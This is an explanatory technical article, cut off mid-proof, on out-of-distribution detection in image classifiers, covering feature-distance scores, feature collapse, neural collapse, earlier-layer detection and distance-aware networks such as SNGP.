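# Novelty that a neural network's own features cannot register

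## How a network scores the novelty of an input

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising, while a neural network is in use, that an input is of a kind its training data did not contain. The task exists because a classifier can only assign the classes it was trained on. A network trained to sort small photographs into cats, airplanes and trucks cannot label a photograph of a dog correctly, and it may well label it "cat" with high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, call such errors silent failures. Their example is a diagnosis model that confidently classifies a difficult case it should pass to a human.

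A novelty detector is meant to catch unfamiliar inputs before anyone relies on the network's answer. It computes a novelty score for each input and compares the score with a threshold. Inputs that score above the threshold go to a person or get no answer. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on cats, airplanes and trucks, then tested whether a novelty score could pick out dogs.

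### Features

A classifier of this sort works in two stages. The first stage, $h$, contains nearly all of the network's layers and turns an image $x$ into a vector of numbers $h(x)$, called the features. The output layer, $g$, then multiplies the features by a matrix $W$ and adds a constant for each class, which gives one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, write the classifier as $f = g \circ h$, which means applying $h$ first and then $g$.

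In ResNet-18 the feature vector has 512 entries. Nobody specifies what each entry should represent. The features result from training, which adjusts $h$ and $g$ together until the output layer separates the classes.

Detectors measure distances between feature vectors because distances between raw images are a poor guide to content. Shifting a photograph of a cat a few pixels to the left can change most of its pixel values but hardly changes a good classifier's features.

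### Distance and density

The best-known feature score comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. After training, one runs the training images through $h$ once more and computes the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class $c$. One also computes a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely the features scatter around their class means in each direction. The score of a new input is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

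$$s(x) = \min_c \, (h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ rescales each direction by the spread of the training data along it, so a given step counts for more where the training data vary little. (Many papers put a minus sign in front, so that high values mean familiar.)

Suppose there were only two features. Cats average (2, 6), airplanes (12, 1) and trucks (12, 6). Around these means the first feature has variance 4 and the second 0.25, with no correlation between them. Input A has features (5, 6) and input B has features (2, 8). In ordinary distance B lies closer to the cat mean, at 2 units against 3 for A. The Mahalanobis calculation reverses the order:

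- A: 3²/4 + 0²/0.25 = 2.25
- B: 0²/4 + 2²/0.25 = 16

The other two class means are farther from both inputs, so these are the scores. If the features of each class followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, about 95% of training images would score below 6. A threshold of 6 accepts A and flags B because cats vary widely along the first feature and very little along the second.

Lee and colleagues justified the Gaussian model by noting that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance produce class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. But a softmax classifier need not have Gaussian features. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that the lengths of the feature vectors in several strong image networks vary far more than the model allows. As a result, inputs with short feature vectors tend to score as familiar, whatever they depict. Rescaling every feature vector to length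 one before any other computation consistently improved detection across 44 networks.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) drop the Gaussian assumption altogether in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. They store the feature vectors of all training images, scaled to length one, and score a new input's novelty by its distance to the $k$-th nearest stored vector. They use $k = 50$ for a ten-class dataset and $k = 200$ for a hundred-class one. With $k = 1$, a single unusual training image would make any input near it look familiar. They set the threshold using only familiar inputs, typically so that 95% of them score below it.

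A third approach estimates how densely the training data fill the region where the input lands. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, fit one Gaussian to the features of each class, with its own mean and covariance, and add them up in proportion to class size:

$$q(z) = \sum_y q(z \mid y)\, q(y), \qquad z = h(x)$$

An input counts as novel when its density is low. Novelty should wear off with exposure, and adding an unfamiliar input to the training set and refitting does raise the density around it. In the two-feature example, with equal classes, the density at B is nearly a thousand times lower than at A. Mukhoti and colleagues offered this method as a simpler substitute for networks with specialised output layers, such as Gaussian processes, whose uncertainty is designed to grow with distance from the data. But according to Müller and Hein, nobody had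 by 2025 made such mixtures work as an add-on detector at the scale of ImageNet, the standard dataset of a thousand object classes.

### Scores from the output

The older method, which takes less computation, uses only the network's output, not its features. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline scores an input by its maximum softmax probability, the probability of the predicted class, and treats low values as a sign of novelty. This probability is misleading if read literally as confidence, since their digit classifier gave random noise an average of 91%.

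Part of the trouble is that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of (10, 0, 0) and (5, −5, −5) produce identical probabilities, although the second set is lower throughout. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep the overall level by computing an energy from the logits $f_i(x)$:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)}$$

Higher energy means the input is more novel. (The full formula has a temperature parameter, here set to one.) In one comparison, a network's softmax confidence was nearly equal for a familiar photograph (1.0) and an image of a house number (0.99), which it had never been trained on. The energies were further apart, at −11.19 for the photograph and −7.11 for the house number.

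The energy score is computed from the logits, so it still misses any feature information that the output layer discards. *CORE* (2026) describes this as a blind spot of all logit-based scores, which register only the part of the feature vector that $W$ uses. In the cat, airplane and truck network, $W$ maps 512 features to three logits, so the features can change along at least 509 independent directions without changing the logits, the softmax probability or the energy. Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbour distance and density are all computed from the full feature vector, which is the main argument for using them.

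A low softmax probability can also mean that two known classes both fit the input. For example, a scrawled digit that might be a 4 or a 9 is ambiguous but not new. To separate ambiguity from novelty, Mukhoti and colleagues use the softmax output to measure the first and feature density to measure the second.

### What counts as new, and how researchers grade a detector

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark suite, more precisely defines a distribution as OOD when almost all of its probability falls in regions where the training distribution has practically none. For example, photographs of cars are OOD for a dataset of labelled animals.

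An input can differ from the training data through a semantic shift, where it depicts something outside the training classes, or a covariate shift, where it still belongs to a training class but its appearance has changed. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as independent axes. For example, a bicycle may be a new category for a system, while familiar categories look different at night.

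Researchers disagree about whether a detector should react to the second kind, and both positions are reasonable. *COOkeD* (2025) counts covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to handle them, and Zhang and colleagues likewise count a blurry image of a dog as a dog. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* argues that a detector should also flag images taken at night, because the classifier's accuracy is likely to drop.

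Papers define "near" and "far" OOD differently. In *COOkeD*, near-OOD data differ from the training data only semantically, while far-OOD data also look different. Zhang and colleagues sort by content for CIFAR-10, a dataset of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They count other objects as near, and digits, textures and scenes as far. For ImageNet, they found no clear semantic line and sorted datasets by how poorly existing detectors performed on them, so it is unsurprising that detectors do worse on the near group. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measure distance with CLIP, a separate model trained on images and text. By this measure, house numbers are at a middle distance from CIFAR-10 but far from TinyImageNet, another object dataset. A "near-OOD" result in one paper may therefore not be comparable with one in another.

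Papers on novelty detection often report AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random novel input as more novel than a random familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The measure depends only on the ranking, so Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline could give noise 91% confidence and still reach an AUROC of 0.90 at separating noise from digits, because real digits mostly got even higher confidence.

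FPR95 is the share of novel inputs that pass as familiar when the threshold is set to let 95% of familiar inputs pass. Lower is better. It can vary widely between kinds of novelty. Sun and colleagues used Mahalanobis distance on one CIFAR-10 network and measured an FPR95 of 9% on house numbers and 84% on photographs of places.

Two tests can also look about equally hard by AUROC but not by FPR95. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collected 655 images from ImageNet's own validation set that turned out to show none of its thousand classes, and tried 21 novelty scores on eight image classifiers. For one of the strongest classifiers, the best AUROC on these images was 0.842, close to the 0.833 it reached on an older OOD dataset. Its best FPR95 was 65%, against 48% on the older set.

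Scores from the Mahalanobis family had the lowest FPR95 on six of the eight classifiers, so feature distance remains a leading method in late 2026. The best combination of classifier and score still misclassified 64% of the new images as familiar.

### Two questions about novelty

Every feature score measures how unusual an input is in terms of the quantities that $h$ computes, but a person overseeing the system wants to know whether it was unprepared for the situation. Li and colleagues similarly distinguish between asking whether an input's features lie far from the training features and asking whether the input comes from a different distribution.

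The detector's score should match the overseer's judgment of novelty as long as the differences that matter to the overseer also change the features. The two could disagree in either direction. A familiar truck photographed at night may land far from the other trucks and raise an alarm that the overseer considers pointless. The more dangerous error is to miss a novel input, which may happen when the input differs from everything in training along an unrepresented dimension, meaning a way inputs can vary that leaves the features unchanged or nearly so. To separate cats from airplanes and trucks, a network might need to register little more than fur and wheels, and a dog, like a cat, has fur and no wheels. If the dog lands at (2.5, 6.2) in the two-feature example, its score is 0.22, which makes it more typical of cats than most cats are. Researchers use the term feature collapse for the general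 failure in which OOD inputs receive the features of familiar ones.

Whether a person would count an input as new is not always settled either. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, imagine a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles, and ask whether a cat is new to it. The cat is not new if the classifier has in effect learned to separate animals from vehicles, but it is new if users need the classifier to recognise dogs. The training data fit both readings, and the choice depends on what the system is for.

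Each score described here, including those computed from the network's output, depends only on the feature vector $h(x)$. If $h$ maps an image of a dog and an image of a cat to the same vector, every score is the same for both, and no choice of threshold, covariance or $k$ can separate them.

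## How training removes differences that a novelty score would need

Whether a network gives a dog the features of a cat depends on what training did to the differences between them. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) coined the term feature collapse for unfamiliar inputs that receive familiar features. They met the problem while building DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), a detector that keeps one reference point per class in feature space, called a centroid, and measures uncertainty as the distance from an input's features to the nearest centroid. Training moves the features of each training image towards the centroid of its own class and away from the others. This does not determine where the features of an image unlike the training data will end up, and they may end up on a centroid.

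Making the output layer less confident does not fix this. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes the same failure in Gaussian processes that take learned features as their input. These processes base their uncertainty on distances between features, so they give no extra uncertainty to a dog whose features have collapsed onto those of cats. The paper concludes that the constraint should be placed on the feature extractor $h$ (spectral normalization is a common choice).

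Some later papers use the term more broadly. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) applies it whenever distinct inputs get identical features. Some collapse in this sense is desirable, because a classifier should give two photographs of cats nearly the same features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also note that collapse can help accuracy. Collapse harms novelty detection when the merged inputs include unfamiliar ones.

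### What the classification loss leaves alone

Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the network gives high probability to the correct class of each training image. The loss depends on the features $h(x)$ only through the output $g(h(x))$.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a toy problem. Each input is a pair of numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of $x_1$, occasionally flipped at random. The best possible classifier uses only the sign of $x_1$. Any influence of $x_2$ on the output adds noise, so training tends to push that influence towards zero.

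A network's predictions can ignore $x_2$ in two ways. The feature extractor $h$ can drop $x_2$, or $h$ can keep it while the output layer $g$ gives it a weight of zero. Both networks make the same predictions, so the loss does not favour either. But a detector that measures distances between features can pick up differences in $x_2$ only if $h$ keeps it.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove a stronger result for an idealised learner. They consider training data from a single domain, such as X-rays, and divide each image into class features $x_y$, which determine the label, and domain features $x_d$, which mark it as an X-ray. The two parts are statistically independent. The learner chooses a representation $z$ that minimises

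$$I(x; z) - \beta\, I(z; y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the terms. The learner thus keeps as little as possible about the image while keeping what predicts the label. Within a single domain, $x_d$ contributes nothing to predicting the label. Retaining any of it raises the first term and gains nothing in the second, so the optimal $z$ satisfies $I(x_d; z) = 0$. The paper's example is a model that classifies Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur because it ignores the purple. (A related result, the label blindness theorem, concerns features learned without labels.)

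The proof does not fully support the paper's claim that collapse is inevitable. Ordinary cross-entropy has no term that penalizes unused information, and the paper acknowledges that real networks may compress only partly. The mutual information is also defined over the training distribution, so a network could ignore $x_2$ throughout the range that occurs in training and still respond at 1000, for instance through a unit that outputs zero until $x_2$ passes 10. Training does not reward a network for registering this kind of novelty, but the network may still register it.

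### Equal features give equal scores

The argument that no feature score can separate inputs with equal features has three steps:

1. The score is a function of the features, $s(x) = S(h(x))$. The function $S$ may use class means, covariances, stored training vectors or anything else fixed in advance.
2. Some novel input $x'$ has the same features as some familiar input $x$, so $h(x') = h(x)$.
3. Therefore $s(x') = s(x)$, whatever $S$ is.

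The same reasoning applies to groups of inputs. If novel inputs have the same distribution of features as familiar ones, every such score has an AUROC of 0.5. Even a classifier trained on labelled examples of the novelty would do no better if it also received only $h(x)$.

Step 1 is true by construction for scores computed from the final feature vector alone, but it fails for methods that also use earlier layers, or that alter the input slightly and observe how the features change. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that Lee and colleagues, who introduced the Mahalanobis score, needed both additions to get competitive results.

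Step 2 is an empirical claim, and the dispute is mostly about how often it holds. Two different photographs rarely have exactly equal features. If their features are only close, the outcome depends on how much $S$ magnifies the remaining difference.

Comparing two points in the toy problem shows how large that effect can be. One is a test point with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1000$, which is a thousand standard deviations from anything typical of training. The other is an ordinary point with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$.

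Suppose $h$ keeps only $x_1$. Both points have the single feature 1, and no score can tell them apart.

Now suppose $h$ keeps $x_1$ and $0.001 \times x_2$. The second feature is 0 for the ordinary point and 1 for the test point, so the Euclidean distance between them is 1. But in training, that feature has a standard deviation of only 0.001. Mahalanobis distance divides by this standard deviation, which completely undoes the shrinking and gives a distance of 1000.

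In practice the covariance matrix may be nearly impossible to invert, so people often add a small constant to the variances. Adding 0.01 raises the variance of the second feature from 0.000001 to 0.010001. Its standard deviation becomes about 0.1, so the Mahalanobis distance falls from 1000 to about 10.

| What $h$ keeps | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance | Mahalanobis, 0.01 added to variances |
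|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ and $0.001 \times x_2$ | 1 | 1000 | about 10 |

These differences affect which points the detector accepts. The two class means lie at about −0.8 and 0.8 on the first feature. If the score is Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean, the threshold that accepts 95% of training points is about 1.16. The test point is 1.02 from its nearest mean, so the detector accepts it. Both versions of Mahalanobis distance flag it. But the stabilised version would accept a point with $x_2 = 100$, because its squared distance is about 1.1, well below the corresponding threshold of 3.6. Without the added constant, the squared distance would be about 10,000.

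Jimenez and Katzfuss trained a small network on nearly the same problem. It had five hidden layers, four of them two units wide. They moved a training point along $x_2$, which doesn't change the label. Under a tight limit on how far each layer could stretch its input, the last hidden layer still separated the moved point from the original. Under a looser limit, the last hidden layer appeared to merge the two, although an earlier layer kept them apart. The plots cover only one training point, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

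Collapse is therefore usually a matter of degree. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) states that feature collapse makes detection from high-level features impossible, which is right when $h$ removes the difference entirely. When $h$ only shrinks the difference, detection depends on the score, how accurately one can estimate the covariance, and what else varies in the same direction.

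Whether a detector should flag the test point is a separate question. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suggest that a wildly abnormal $x_2$ deserves attention if it is a medical measurement, but not if it is the surface temperature of a distant planet.

### Dogs in a network trained on cats

An experiment by Li and colleagues shows how much of the difference between classes an ordinary image network can lose. Their ResNet-18 classified its three known classes, cats, airplanes and trucks, with 95% accuracy. When they gave it dogs and plotted the two directions in which the features varied most, the dogs almost entirely overlapped the cats.

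Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537 at picking out the dogs, barely better than chance.

The choice of classes probably explains this. A network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, including dogs, would have to keep whatever distinguishes a cat from a dog.

The result does not prove that $h$ maps dogs exactly onto cats. A two-dimensional plot leaves out 510 of the 512 feature dimensions, which could contain a small difference that Mahalanobis distance fails to bring out. One could check by training a classifier on labelled features of both animals. Li and colleagues took this approach with ImageNet networks, and their classifier also made errors. A detector in use has no labelled dogs to learn from, so a difference that survives only in some unknown direction among hundreds may be of little help to it.

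### Neural collapse is a different thing

Feature collapse is easy to confuse with neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found in networks that keep training after they already classify practically every training image correctly. The loss can still fall at that stage, because the network can keep raising its confidence. Across seven datasets and three kinds of network, 480 models in all, they measured four tendencies:

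- The features of each class converge to the class mean, so the within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ goes to zero.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible. With $C$ classes the cosine of each angle approaches $-1/(C-1)$. For cats, airplanes and trucks that is −1/2, so the three means would form an equilateral triangle.
- The output layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
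- The network's decision comes down to choosing the class with the nearest mean.

Neural collapse concerns training images within a class, whereas feature collapse concerns images from outside all the classes, and either can occur without the other. If a network trained on cats but not dogs mapped every training cat to a single point and the dogs a short distance away, neural collapse would be complete and the dogs would be easy to detect. If it scattered cats and dogs over the same wide region, the dogs would have undergone feature collapse without any neural collapse. Neural collapse need not extend even to new images of the training classes. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that the collapse of a ResNet-18's features on CIFAR-10's training images did not carry over to its test images.

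Experiments have given conflicting results on whether neural collapse helps out-of-distribution detection. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared the layers of a VGG17 network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with stronger collapse had better detection by the energy score, with a correlation of 0.77. Depth varies along with collapse across these layers, so the correlation alone is little evidence that collapse causes better detection.

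In a second, more informative experiment, Harun and colleagues added two layers with fixed weights that encourage collapse, and the network passed 65% of novel images as familiar at the usual 95% setting. When they let the same two layers train freely, the features collapsed less and the share rose to 74%. Both results are poor, but the network with more collapsed features did better.

Two papers suggest the opposite. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that CenterLoss, a penalty that draws features towards their class centre, makes detection worse. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that some networks fail to detect simple geometric structure because of the compression that comes with neural collapse.

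These findings may be compatible. Tight clusters make inputs outside them easier to detect, which helps when a novel input differs in a way that $h$ still registers. But a network can tighten its clusters by discarding differences among cats, such as colour or background. An input that is novel only in its colour or background would then be harder to detect.

### What keeps unused information and what removes it

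An untrained network's random weights mix the parts of an image together but discard surprisingly little information. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) used artificial images that each had one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. The researchers passed these images through two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and trained a linear classifier, called a decoder, to recover each property from the upper layers.

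Before the network had any training, the decoder recovered all three properties well above chance. It recovered colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. From the same layer, it identified both the large and the small letter in more than 60% of images of large letters built out of small ones, compared with 4.3% by chance.

Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks to classify the images by one property while the others varied independently of the label. The relevant property became easier to decode, while the irrelevant ones became harder to decode than in the untrained network but stayed above chance. This is good evidence that training removes only part of the unused information.

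Training sometimes suppressed useful properties too. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, the networks favoured colour, and shape became harder to decode from some of AlexNet's layers than it had been before training.

A decoder has an advantage over a novelty score because it learns from labelled examples where to find a property. It may therefore recover one that contributes too little to a distance to change any decision.

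#### Residual connections and earlier layers

Residual connections also help preserve unused information. They add a layer's input to its output, so a difference between two inputs carries forward unless the learned part of the layer cancels it. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on images of clothing. In VGG-16 and LeNet, which have no residual connections, the feature densities of digits and clothing overlapped. A ResNet-18 with residual connections and spectral normalization separated them better.

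That comparison changes two things at once. Jimenez and Katzfuss ran the same test without spectral normalization and found an AUROC of 0.99 for ResNet-18 and 0.93 for VGG-16, so the residual network did well without it. But the two networks differ in other ways too, and Li and colleagues' network, also a ResNet-18, did not preserve the difference between cats and dogs despite its residual connections.

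Earlier layers may still contain differences that are missing from the final features. Each stage of a network computes its output from the output of the stage before, so a difference that one stage has removed completely cannot reappear later. In Hermann and Lampinen's trained AlexNets, the irrelevant properties were easiest to decode from the last convolutional layer and became harder to decode in the fully connected layers after it.

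#### Weight decay, augmentation and long training

Several ordinary training practices, including weight decay, can remove differences that a novelty score would need. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight keeps its size only if the gradient of the loss counteracts the shrinkage. If the output layer already ignores a feature that carries $x_2$, the loss provides no gradient through that feature to the weights that produce it, and they shrink toward zero.

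With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, plain gradient descent multiplies such a weight by 0.99995 at every step. After 350 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128, about a thousandth of the weight remains, the same factor as in the toy problem. This calculation leaves out momentum, which speeds up the shrinking, a falling learning rate, which slows it, and noise in the gradients, which disturbs it. Papyan and colleagues used this weight decay, batch size and number of passes for CIFAR-10, but all their runs included weight decay, so their results do not isolate its effect.

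Data augmentation acts more directly, by adding altered copies of the training images, such as crops and mirror images, with the original labels. The loss then penalises the network when its answer changes under those alterations. Li and colleagues point out that this is deliberate, because people want a classifier to cope with harmless changes in appearance, and that it conflicts with using the same classifier to detect those changes. But orientation can matter to a medical diagnosis, as Yang, Kar and colleagues note. A network trained to treat mirror images alike may therefore miss something a radiologist would notice.

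Papyan and colleagues observed neural collapse in networks trained without augmentation, so augmentation is not necessary for it. But Harun and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which augmentation, image resolution and the number of classes all strongly affected collapse in intermediate layers.

Longer training gives these pressures more time to act. Complete neural collapse requires continuing well past zero training error, but according to *MahaVar* (2026), the same trends appear well before that. Stopping when the error reaches zero is therefore unlikely to prevent them entirely.

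#### Narrow training data

The clearest before-and-after comparison involves narrow training data. Yang, Kar and colleagues began with DINOv2, an image model trained on a very broad collection of pictures. They tested it on datasets that each cover one domain, such as butterflies, satellite images or colon tissue, using nearest-neighbour distance as the novelty score. With the threshold set, as usual, to accept 95% of images from the dataset's own domain, an average of 0.9% of images from other domains also passed as familiar. After they trained the model further to classify the images in each narrow dataset, that average rose to 25.4%.

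The extra training also helped with unseen classes from the same domain, where the share that passed fell from 79.7% to 61.9%. The network had got better at the distinctions needed for its labels but worse at recognising that an image came from a different domain.

Much of the information that seems missing may still be present in weakened form. For a ResNet-50 trained on colon tissue, softmax probability passed 53% of images from other domains as familiar, while Mahalanobis distance passed 12.5%. The paper acknowledges that it did not measure how much domain information the features hold. Poor detection could also mean that the score makes bad use of information the features still contain.

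### Choosing an earlier layer

If earlier layers keep differences that the last layer has lost, a detector could use those layers' features without changing the network. Jimenez and Katzfuss's method, probabilistic skip connections, does this and uses measures of neural collapse to choose the layer.

They compute two numbers for every layer. One is the share of the features' total variance that lies within classes:

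$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_W)}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_T)}$$

Here $\Sigma_T$ is the covariance of all the training features around their overall mean, and $\operatorname{tr}$ sums the variances on the diagonal. They treat a layer as collapsed if the ratio is below 0.2. The ratio is about 0.13 in the earlier two-feature example with cats at (2, 6), so those features would count as collapsed.

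The other number is the accuracy of a simple classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean in that layer. High accuracy means the layer has already organised the images by class. The method picks the layer with the highest accuracy among those with a ratio above 0.2. It also includes a neighbouring layer if the ratio is very close to 0.2.

Intermediate layers can have a very large number of features. In one ResNet-50, a full covariance matrix for the chosen layer would have had 131,072 rows and columns. Jimenez and Katzfuss therefore compress the features before applying the density score that Mukhoti and colleagues use on the last layer.

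On the test with digits and clothing, moving to an earlier layer raised VGG-16's AUROC from 0.93 to 1.0. ResNet-18's stayed at 0.99, which left little room for improvement. On CIFAR-10, predicting from an earlier layer lowered a larger residual network's accuracy only slightly, from 96.0% to 95.8%, and brought its predicted probabilities closer to its actual accuracy.

Whether the method would detect a dog among cats is less clear. Jimenez and Katzfuss tested novelty detection only with clothing and digits, which look nothing alike. The variance ratio also measures how much training images of one class differ from one another. A layer may preserve plenty of variation among cats, such as in pose and colour, and still give dogs the same range of features. Applying the method to Li and colleagues' network would be a more demanding test.

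## The case for networks that preserve input distances

A network can be trained so that every layer keeps the differences a novelty score needs, rather than searched after training for a layer that still holds them. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) made an influential argument for this approach in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* and introduced a method for it, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). (They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who proposed the energy score.) The SNGP argument starts from what a classifier should predict for an input unlike its training data and ends with a limit on each layer's weights.

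### What to predict outside the training domain

Training data come from only part of the space of possible inputs, called the training domain. A classifier can learn how labels depend on inputs within this domain, but even unlimited training data would not determine the right labels outside it. Liu and colleagues give the example of a weather chatbot, whose users may ask about anything.

Defining the best prediction for such inputs requires a loss. The argument requires a strictly proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. One example is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome. Calibration error, a common measure of whether confidence matches accuracy, does not qualify, because a classifier that always outputs the overall class frequencies is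 perfectly calibrated even though it ignores its input and so cannot distinguish one input from another.

Let $p$ be the model's predictions, $p^*$ the true label probabilities and $S(p, p^*)$ the expected loss over all inputs. Since $p^*$ is unknown outside the domain, nobody can minimise $S$ directly. Liu and colleagues minimise its worst case instead:

$$\inf_p \; \sup_{p^*} \; S(p, p^*)$$

Here $p^*$ may be any distribution that agrees with the training data inside the domain. The problem resembles a game in which the model makes its predictions first and an adversary then chooses the labels outside the domain.

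The game has a unique solution. Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that $x$ belongs to the training domain, $p_{\text{in}}$ the predictions learned there, and $K$ the number of classes. The best prediction is

$$p(y \mid x) = \pi(x)\, p_{\text{in}}(y \mid x) + \bigl(1 - \pi(x)\bigr)\,\frac{1}{K}$$

The model should use what it has learned for inputs inside the domain and give every class the same probability for inputs outside it. Suppose a network with three classes, cats, airplanes and trucks, gives an image probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, but the image has only a 20% chance of belonging to the domain. Averaging the network's prediction and the uniform one, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, lowers the probability of "cat" to 0.45 and raises the other two to 0.28 each.

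A short calculation shows why the answer outside the domain is uniform. If the true class is $k$, the Brier loss equals

$$\sum_j p_j^2 - 2p_k + 1$$

With three classes, a uniform prediction has a loss of 2/3 whichever class is true. Any other prediction has a larger sum of squares and gives at least one class a probability below 1/3, so its loss is more than 2/3 if the adversary picks that class. For example, the prediction (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) has a loss of 0.06 if the adversary picks the favoured class but 1.46 if it picks either of the others. The paper proves the same result for a broad family of scoring rules that includes the log loss.

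Liu and colleagues use the formula to show that any optimal prediction depends on how likely the input is to come from the training domain. They do not offer it as an algorithm, because it needs $\pi(x)$, which is unknown in practice. The journal version of their work, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022), adds that the rule is conservative. If a classifier trained to recognise trucks is given a pickup truck, the true label is hardly adversarial, so favouring "truck" makes sense.

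### Distance awareness and its two conditions

To estimate $\pi(x)$, Liu and colleagues reason, a model needs some notion of how far an input lies from the training data. They support this step by plausibility, not by proof. They call a model input distance aware if some summary $u(x)$ of its predictions, such as their entropy or variance, satisfies

$$u(x) = v\bigl(d(x, \mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}})\bigr)$$

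where $\mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}}$ is the training domain, $v$ is a monotonic function and $d$ is the average squared distance from $x$ to inputs in that domain. (The 2022 version drops the square.) The distance must come from a metric that suits the data. For sentences, they suggest similarity of meaning.

Taken literally, the definition has an odd consequence, because the average squared Euclidean distance is smallest at the mean of the whole training set, which may lie in an empty gap between classes. The paper's example model behaves more sensibly because it responds mainly to nearby training points.

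That model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. A kernel determines how strongly the function's values at two points are correlated, and here the kernel is

$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - x' \rVert^2\right)$$

Observing the function at a training point removes uncertainty there and reduces it nearby. With a single training point, observed without noise, the variance at distance $d$ from it is $1 - e^{-d^2}$. The variance is 0 at the point itself, 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2, and it approaches 1 farther away.

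An ordinary output layer's confidence instead depends on distance from the decision boundary. For example, a classifier might have one feature $h$, two classes and a logit of $2h$, with training data around −2 and 2. Its confidence is 0.98 at $h = 2$ and almost 1 at $h = 10$, which is far from any training data.

A Gaussian process applied directly to images generalises poorly, so in practice it has to work on a network's features. Liu and colleagues therefore split distance awareness into two conditions:

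- The output layer must give an uncertainty that reflects distance between feature vectors. A Gaussian process with the kernel above does so.
- The feature extractor must keep distances between features in line with distances between inputs.

The second condition amounts to requiring that $h$ be bi-Lipschitz, meaning that for some positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$ and all pairs of inputs,

$$L_1 \lVert x - x' \rVert \le \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \le L_2 \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

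The upper bound keeps small, meaningless changes, such as pixel noise, from moving the features too far. The lower bound prevents feature collapse, in which different inputs share the same features.

Distance between pixels or words can correspond poorly to distance in meaning, but Liu and colleagues argued in 2022 that a bound on surface distance still implies a looser bound on distance in meaning. For example, adding "not" to a sentence barely changes its words but may reverse its meaning. If the change in meaning is five times the change in wording, the lower constant for that pair of sentences is $L_1/5$ instead of $L_1$. The guarantee still holds, but its strength varies from pair to pair.

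### Why a residual block cannot erase a difference

An upper limit on how much a network stretches distances does not by itself prevent collapse, because a function that maps every input to zero satisfies it. Residual connections provide the lower limit, because each block adds its input back to whatever it computes.

Write a block as $b(x) = x + r(x)$, where $r$ is the learned part. Suppose $r$ has a Lipschitz constant $a$ below 1, so that $\lVert r(x) - r(x') \rVert \le a \lVert x - x' \rVert$ for every pair of inputs. The proof takes four steps:

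1. Subtracting the outputs for two inputs gives $b(x) - b(x') = (x - x') + (r(x) - r(x'))$.
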